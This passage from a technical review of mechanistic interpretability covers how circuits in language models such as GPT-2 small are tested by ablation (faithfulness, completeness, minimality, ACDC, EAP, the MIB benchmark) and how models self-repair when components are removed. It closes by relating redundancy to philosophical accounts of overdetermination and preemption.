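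One of the sets it found consists of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. Wang and colleagues could not interpret sets that mix types of head like this. Their result shows that heads outside the circuit, or the circuit's own heads at other token positions, matter once these five are removed. It doesn't show which ones, so when a circuit fails the completeness test, a researcher knows to add something but not what to add.

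Wang and colleagues also scored a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and some of the weaker early heads. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so it matches the model's average performance better than the full circuit does. But removing heads at random or a whole class at a time shows that it is incomplete. For instance, removing the name movers barely affects the model's performance because backup heads replace them, but the naive circuit has no backups. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits score about equally badly. The case for including the backup heads therefore rests on the milder completeness tests, since faithfulness alone would favour leaving them out.

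Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, because removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for at least one choice of K. Wang and colleagues usually set K to the rest of the head's class and chose it more carefully when that didn't work. The table shows five of their results.

| Head v | Already removed (K) | Score before removing v | Score after | Change, as a share of 3.56 |
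|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, name mover | nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6, name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 10.7, negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 0.1, duplicate token head | 0.10 and 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | the other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Because the formula takes absolute values, a head passes whether its removal hurts or helps. The negative name movers therefore pass, as they should, but name mover 9.6 also passes, because removing it improved the circuit. Backup head 9.0 passes with a change of 0.04 and would fail if the threshold were 2%. In the first row, the intact circuit scores 2.62, which is 74% of the model's score rather than the 87% reported for faithfulness.

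### Pruning by threshold

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the edges, which are the connections between components. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the full model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. With τ at 0.05, for example, it would delete the edge if the divergence rose from 0.20 to 0.22 and keep it if the divergence rose to 0.30.

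An edge thus belongs to an ACDC circuit if removing it from the remaining network would change the output by more than a set threshold. The threshold sets the balance between faithfulness and size, and the procedure doesn't test completeness. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

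ACDC did less well at finding components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on IOI with the logit difference as the measure, it missed the negative name movers. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. The researchers also report that results depend heavily on the choice of measure and settings and, in one experiment, on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges.

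ACDC's developers judged it by comparing its circuits with ones found by hand, but conceded that the manual circuits probably include superfluous edges and lack important ones. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argue that such overlap can't replace a test of faithfulness. They studied edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. This saves a lot of work, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. EAP's circuits share many components with manual ones, but on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, they were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods Hanna and colleagues tested did better because they gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which was essential to the task.

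Comparing circuits across tasks led to the same conclusion. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) share 58% of the components that appear in either. On a scale where each task's own circuit scores 1, the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. One missing edge can ruin an otherwise correct circuit, and a count of shared components gives that edge no extra weight.

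Hanna and colleagues didn't test completeness, noting that doing so is resource-intensive and that no one knows which ablations would be sensible to try. They still expect it to narrow the set of candidate circuits, since many may reach a given level of faithfulness but few should also be complete.

### The experimenter's choices

The substitute value is only one of the choices that affect a faithfulness score. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared a few such choices when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied a larger set in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They describe an ablation test by six choices:

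- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating components. Ablating a component changes what every later part of the model receives from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one later part. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the edges outside the circuit at the specified token positions, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did. They find this worrying because edge ablation fits the original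 hypothesis best. Ignoring token positions lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether logit differences are averaged before or after converting to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and on the IOI data the other order gives substantially higher scores. Scores on individual sentences varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

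Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablation methods test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its exact workings are known. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge therefore appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces that information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which removes it. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with corrupted activations, and their algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

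They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a unique best circuit, because the ablation is part of what defines the task. For IOI, zero ablation would include the components that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that behavior intact and finds the components that pick the right name. This fits the view that components are relevant only to a specified phenomenon, and researchers can handle the dependence on ablation by stating the phenomenon more precisely. The order of averaging, however, doesn't change what the model does, so if a circuit passes under one order and fails under the other, the discrepancy is a weakness in the score.

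### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a principled way to choose the substitute value. They point out that replacing a component's output deletes information that later components need and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the deletion reflects the component's importance. For example, if a researcher replaces a name mover's output with its output from a sentence about Alice, the model loses the signal for "Mary" and gains one for "Alice".

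Their remedy is to replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage. For a component $\mathcal{A}$, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a), \mathcal{M}(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a)$ is the model's output on input X with the component fixed at a, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the normal output. A constant can't carry information about the particular input, so the deletion is total. No other method that substitutes a value independent of the input can give a smaller average loss. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, which can't beat the best constant, and resampling amounts to averaging over many constants.

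Suppose three possible constants give losses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, and the first constant is zero. Zero ablation gives a loss of 0.9, resampling evenly among the three gives about 0.57, and optimal ablation gives 0.3, so at least two thirds of the loss from zero ablation is spoofing. Li and Janson found even larger differences on IOI. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation.

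If these figures are typical, the older methods mostly measured disruption. The new method also gives every researcher the same rule for picking a value, though the result still depends on the chosen task and loss. It doesn't help with redundancy, because a component that others can replace already looks unimportant when ablated, and minimising the damage can only make it look less important.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

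In 2025, a large group of researchers tried to make scores comparable by fixing most of these choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with four tasks, including IOI and school science questions, and four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Everyone's circuits face the same ablation, in which parts outside the circuit take the values they would have on a fixed alternative prompt. Faithfulness is

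$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answers to the original and alternative prompts, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The full model scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

Mueller and colleagues score methods for finding circuits, and not single circuits. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

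$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well, and CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is lower when they behave like the model. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.5 at sizes up to half the model and 1.5 at every larger size short of the full model. The method's CPR is 1, the same as if every circuit had matched the model exactly, but its CMD is 0.5 because the circuits' scores all differ from the model's by 0.5. Circuits can score above 1 by leaving out parts that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name movers. CPR is therefore suited to finding what helps the model succeed, and CMD to explaining everything that affects its answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from a competition based on the benchmark, describes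 the two scores in the same way.

Measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes replaces the minimality test, since a good method has to reach high faithfulness with few edges. Neither score tests completeness. In the three-part model, A alone gives full faithfulness, so a method that ranks A first gets the same scores wherever it ranks B.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to do IOI by a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right edges. The table's last column gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge in that circuit above a random edge outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. EAP-IG refines EAP by averaging gradients over several steps between the two prompts.

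| Method, and ablation used to find the circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit: edges ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge, alternative prompt | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, alternative prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG (activations), alternative prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

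Patching each edge separately gives the exact effect that EAP estimates. It does best on GPT-2 small, but badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

Circuits found with mean or optimal ablation have much worse CMD scores on GPT-2 small than those found with alternative prompts. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation also uses alternative prompts. But when measured against the known circuit, EAP did slightly better with mean or optimal ablation. At least part of the CMD advantage therefore seems to come from using the same ablation to find and evaluate the circuit, so a low CMD is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right edges.

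Scores on the benchmark have continued to improve. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a gradient-based method called RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

Researchers still disagree about the scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that methods that correctly identify a component with a strong negative effect will include it even in small circuits, which lowers those circuits' faithfulness and so worsens the CMD. If so, CMD can penalise methods for finding negative components, even though it was designed to credit them for this. Barez and colleagues have proposed a unified framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, but still list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

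In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) call the existing standards ad hoc. They instead treat an explanation as a simple program that should match the network step by step. For each part of the network, an analyst replaces its computation with the program's corresponding step and checks that the final output stays the same on nearly all inputs. The analyst must also replace all the steps up to that point together, because small errors can add up. These tests are stricter than faithfulness, since a program could give the right answers by the wrong steps. But they assume the analyst has already divided the network into parts.

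## What happens inside a model when a component is removed?

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality compare a model's outputs under different ablations, but they don't measure how the remaining components respond. Researchers study that response by separating two effects of a component. Its *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to a logit, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when researchers alter the component and let the model recompute everything after it. If nothing later in the model responded to the component, ablating it would lower the logit by its direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

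### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit were the first known case of other components compensating for a removed one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how much these heads contribute in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their sentences, GPT-2 small favoured the right name by 2.57. Removing the name movers lowered this only to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

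To check that this rise kept the behaviour going, they removed the name movers again and held the backup heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct effect, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it.

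McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one attention layer or one MLP layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after each ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than that layer's direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information.

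Two responses accounted for the difference. First, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, as layer 20 did when the researchers ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Second, late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

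McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how different these responses are. The output is

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where x is what the ablated component adds, normally equal to the input u, and f is what a later component adds. In the self-repair version, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise f is u. In the erasure version, f is always −x. Let u be 4. With self-repair, the intact output is 4 + 0, and setting x to 0 gives 0 + 4. With erasure, the intact output is 4 − 4, and setting x to 0 gives 0 − 0. The ablation leaves the output unchanged both times, but in the self-repair version a later component switches on, while in the erasure version it follows the same rule as before.

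### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. In Pythia-1B, for instance, they used a million tokens of the model's own training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, to measure self-repair where the head was actually contributing.

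Heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head *raised* the right token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but the size of that effect gave no indication of how much ablating the head would lower the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "70% of the effect comes back", could be right, and that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

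### Three mechanisms

The simplest mechanism doesn't involve any other component changing its behaviour. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that supports the leading answer usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components, so removing its output makes the stream smaller. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right token's logit as

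$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

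For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the tokens examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been increasing it, which is another reason to distrust zero ablation.

Copy suppression is a different mechanism. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, discovered it by studying what head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, does on ordinary web text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

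1. Earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes an output that lowers the logit of "love", which helps the right word, "war".

Head 10.7 attends to a word in the prompt that earlier components predict, and lowers that word's logit. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. The two negative name movers, one of which is head 10.7, accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' contributions to the logit difference after the ablation.

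Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name the more strongly a name mover copies it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. McDougall and colleagues tried to find which part of the name movers' output reduces this attention. Removing the most obvious candidate, the part that raises the logit of "Mary", made little difference for most backup heads. Some other part must matter, but they could not identify it.

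The third mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, resembles copy suppression but occurs in MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 although the head's direct effect was 1.0. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and the most responsive one compensated for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The most responsive neurons vary by token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

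This doesn't explain why a model would have several heads that can move names but leave some of them nearly idle. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the layers of a transformer successively improve a guess at the next token. In their account, many heads can do a given job, and the first to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups started moving names. But they note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to get repaired, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

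### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They proposed that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component already respond to it at a fixed rate in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't reveal this because it only compares the model with and without the component, so they varied a component's signal by degrees.

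Their main task was judging whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and they used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carry between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement x and a(x′) its activation on the partner statement, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a(x′) − a(x). They set the neuron to

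$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two, so it no longer indicates which statement the model has read. If the activations are 6 and 2, for example, the doses 1, 0 and −1 set the neuron to 6, 4 and 2.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later component r. They replaced r's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed correspondingly, and recorded how much of the model's preference for the right verdict disappeared. This is a total effect, because everything after r can respond. They found that it follows an approximately straight line:

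$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here own<sub>r</sub> is what r contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and γ<sub>r</sub> is how strongly r depends on the core. r is called a *relay* if γ<sub>r</sub> is positive and a *counterweight* if it is negative. One counterweight neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −0.36 and a γ of −0.41. Its contribution is −0.77 in the intact model, −0.36 at the midpoint and +0.05 when the core's signal is reversed. The same formula gives all three values, although the first and last alone would suggest that the neuron had adapted to preserve the verdict.

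Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). A nonzero slope shows that a component responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. The lines explained between 82% and 91% of the variance for the median component, depending on the model. After fitting the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues measured the responses at ½ and −½, and the lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variance in these new responses. A gentle curve through the same three points predicted them better, so the linear law is only a good approximation. It also breaks down beyond λ = −1, where most responses level off.

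The model's weights partly show how strong the coupling is. The more closely a core neuron's output aligns with the inputs a later component is sensitive to, the steeper that component's line tends to be. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any experiment, but the same alignment tracks a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

#### Where ordinary ablations fall

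Setting a neuron to any value v amounts to giving it a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The usual ablations therefore all have a place on this axis, but the data choose the dose and the experimenter doesn't.

- Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ. For the neuron with activations of 6 and 2, that is −2, which goes well past reversing the signal.
- Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the reference texts are balanced between true and false. On a single pair it can be far from 0, because the formula divides by Δ. With activations of 4.1 and 3.9 and an average of 4.5, the dose is 5. The largest that Ahmad and colleagues found was 5.1.
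- Resample ablation depends on the text that supplies the new value. If it comes from the same task, the dose is near 1 when that text has the same verdict, so little changes, and near −1 when it has the opposite verdict.

If this is right, some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda observed comes from their method, since resampling changes the model's activations by a different amount each time. This variation can't easily explain the differences between heads.

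#### The IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, and pairs of sentences in which the two names swap positions. They tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, where a change to the core can reach them. Nine of these belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. The tenth, 11.6, doesn't, but Ahmad and colleagues class it as a backup name mover.

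| Head | Class | Slope γ | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
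| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No, nearly flat |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No, nearly flat |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as copy suppression would predict. Head 11.10 has a curved response because it responds to the core largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became a straight line.

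The IOI results are less secure than they appear in the table. When the researchers left the intact model out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one head that the core can't reach now qualified. The main experiments cover only one task, read at a single answer position, and the later components had outputs that promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong". Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model generates longer text.

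### How much of the repair is LayerNorm?

Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% to LayerNorm, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it. These are shares of different things, so the figures need not contradict each other.

| Study | Intervention | What LayerNorm has a share of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of one head | The ablated head's direct effect on the right logit | About 30% |
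| Gong and colleagues | Removal of the three name movers | The growth in the effect of ablating a backup head | About 20% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Reversal, or more, of the core's signal | The change in one later neuron's total effect | At most 4.5% |

Rushing and Nanda calculated their figure as a fraction of the head's direct effect, but elsewhere they call it a fraction of the self-repair. These fractions can differ. For example, if a model restores 60% of a head's direct effect and LayerNorm is responsible for restoring 30%, then LayerNorm accounts for half of the self-repair.

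Ahmad and colleagues looked at one neuron in each of three models and asked how much of the change in its contribution came from rescaling. The amount was bound to be small. A 2% change in scale, which added 0.30 to a logit of 15 in the earlier example, would change a neuron's contribution of −0.77 by only about 0.015. LayerNorm can therefore have a large effect on the whole output while barely affecting any one neuron's contribution. Their intervention also replaces one signal with another instead of deleting it, so the residual stream doesn't necessarily shrink, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't carry over to deletion. The result does show that rescaling can't explain why some neurons switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, since multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

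Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while fixing LayerNorm's scaling factors at their normal values. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so most of that growth was a real change in what the model computes.

### Recruited by damage, or already coupled?

Gong and colleagues describe self-repair as a dormant backup becoming active, so they search for backups by comparing how important components are before and after one is removed. Ahmad and colleagues say the same heads show "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model".

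Both can be right to some extent. Gong and colleagues count a head as dormant if ablating it in the intact model changes little, while Ahmad and colleagues count a coupling as active if the head's contribution varies with the core's signal. For example, a head with an own value of 0.4 and a slope of −0.4 contributes 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 in the intact model, so it is dormant. When the core's signal disappears, the head contributes 0.4. The name movers were suppressing it on every sentence, so the coupling was active even though the head's contribution was zero. This fits well with McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers turn the backups' attention away from the name.

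The two accounts conflict over a head that switches on only when the core's signal is nearly gone, as in the self-repair version of McGrath and colleagues' toy model. Neither team found such a threshold in its IOI data. The half doses fell close to Ahmad and colleagues' lines, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew steadily as they removed more of the name movers.

But the dose experiment covers only part of the backup group. Of the eight backup heads on Wang and colleagues' list, four follow the law and two hardly respond. The other two, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so removing those name movers can't change the output of 9.0 and 9.7. Removing 10.0 can't change it either, because 10.0 is in a later layer. Neither "recruited" nor "released" describes 9.0 and 9.7 well, because if they matter more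 after the ablation, later components must be processing their output differently.

Moving along the dose axis also changes only what differs between the two sentences. At the midpoint, a name mover still writes a blend of "Mary" and "John", whereas zero ablation makes it write nothing. If the unidentified signal that restrains the backups indicates only that *some* name has been supplied, the midpoint would leave that signal in place and ablation would remove it. The effect sizes offer tentative support for an explanation of this kind. The four listed backup heads that follow the law have slopes that add up to about 0.25, which is how much their combined contribution rises between the normal run and the midpoint. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the direct effect of all eight backup heads rose by 1.11. The comparison is rough because 0.25 is a total effect after a change to two name movers,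 while 1.11 is a direct effect after the removal of three.

The evidence that components are already coupled in the intact model is therefore strong for head 10.7 and for neurons that erase, both of which visibly act against the leading answer there. It is weaker for the backup heads, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that they haven't ruled out components that are uncoupled in the intact model and activate only under ablation. An experiment could test this by scaling the name movers' whole output down from normal to zero in small steps and recording the backup heads at each step. A head that was already coupled would respond from the first step, while one that activates only under ablation would not respond until the output had fallen past some threshold.

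## Why do tests of one component at a time miss redundant parts?

Only someone who already knew that the name movers and the backup heads do related jobs would think to run that experiment. Most circuit searches begin without such knowledge and intervene on one component at a time, so they can miss redundant components. Philosophers of causation have struggled with the same problem for decades.

### Overdetermination and preemption

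In 1973, David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred with C but not without it. Ablation tests the second condition. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted Lewis's approach without allowing for its known weaknesses.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. Without Suzy's rock, Billy's would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa, so by Lewis's definition the shattering depends on neither rock. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, where several causes operate at once and each would have been enough.

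If Suzy's rock instead arrives first, Billy's flies through empty air. Her rock breaks the bottle, but the bottle would still have broken without it. This is *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect and stops another from producing it. Active redundancy in a mechanism is a kind of overdetermination, and a dormant backup is a preempted part.

Lewis allowed that C can also cause E through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. That doesn't help here, because the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of either rock's flight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to a "fairly radical revision" of his theory in 2000. In the later version, an event can also count as a cause if it influences how or when the effect occurs.

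Another weakness of asking "would it have happened without this?" is that the answer depends on what would have happened instead. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, Bob would have survived Jane's half dose, so Julie counts as a cause. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, the two halves would still have killed him, so neither woman counts as a cause. Dyrkolbotn thinks this test is hard to fault when it identifies a cause, but that it identifies too few. In a patching experiment, the corrupted prompt supplies the alternative, so a researcher's choice of prompt can hide a cause in the same way.

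### How common is this in networks?

Two rocks rarely hit a bottle at the same moment, but Mueller expects this kind of redundancy to be common in neural networks. The neurons of an MLP layer all act at once, and some of them probably affect later components in similar ways. Engineers can also delete many of a model's parameters, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance.

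Redundancy can arise wherever a later component saturates. Suppose a neuron's output rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as its input grows. When two earlier neurons are both silent, its input is −4 and its output is 0.018. Each earlier neuron adds 8 to the input when active, so one alone raises the output to 0.982 and both raise it to almost exactly 1. If both are active, ablating either one lowers the output by less than 0.02, while ablating both lowers it by 0.98.

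Two components can also look redundant only because the prompts are too narrow. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. On prompts that contain both kinds of term, the neurons seem redundant. More varied prompts would show that they respond to different terms.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He says that ablation will find the component that normally does the work, and that a researcher can then find the backup by removing that component first. But ablation finds the first component only if the backup compensates incompletely. If the backup compensates fully, removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged, so the test misses both. Overdetermination is harder to investigate because a researcher who has found neither component doesn't know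 what to remove first.

He concedes, however, that no one had demonstrated full overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Components with similar effects usually add to one another, so each still makes a measurable difference. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated early MLP layers in GPT-2 small while it completed sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Removing MLP 1 alone lowered the lead of the valid endings by 0.37, and removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89, so the two layers are partly redundant even though each has a measurable effect alone.

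Components that only partly duplicate each other can still be missed, because removing one may have only a small effect, and researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold. Mueller argues that these omissions wouldn't be random. Some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, and the circuits found for those behaviours would be missing the most components. This weakens the case for accepting a few omissions to keep the search manageable.

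### Two Boolean models

Two small logical models show what each test can detect. All variables are 0 or 1. The input x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and y is 1 when the behaviour occurs.

$$\text{Model 1:}\quad a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad y = a \text{ OR } b$$

$$\text{Model 2:}\quad a = x, \qquad b = x \text{ AND NOT } a, \qquad y = a \text{ OR } b$$

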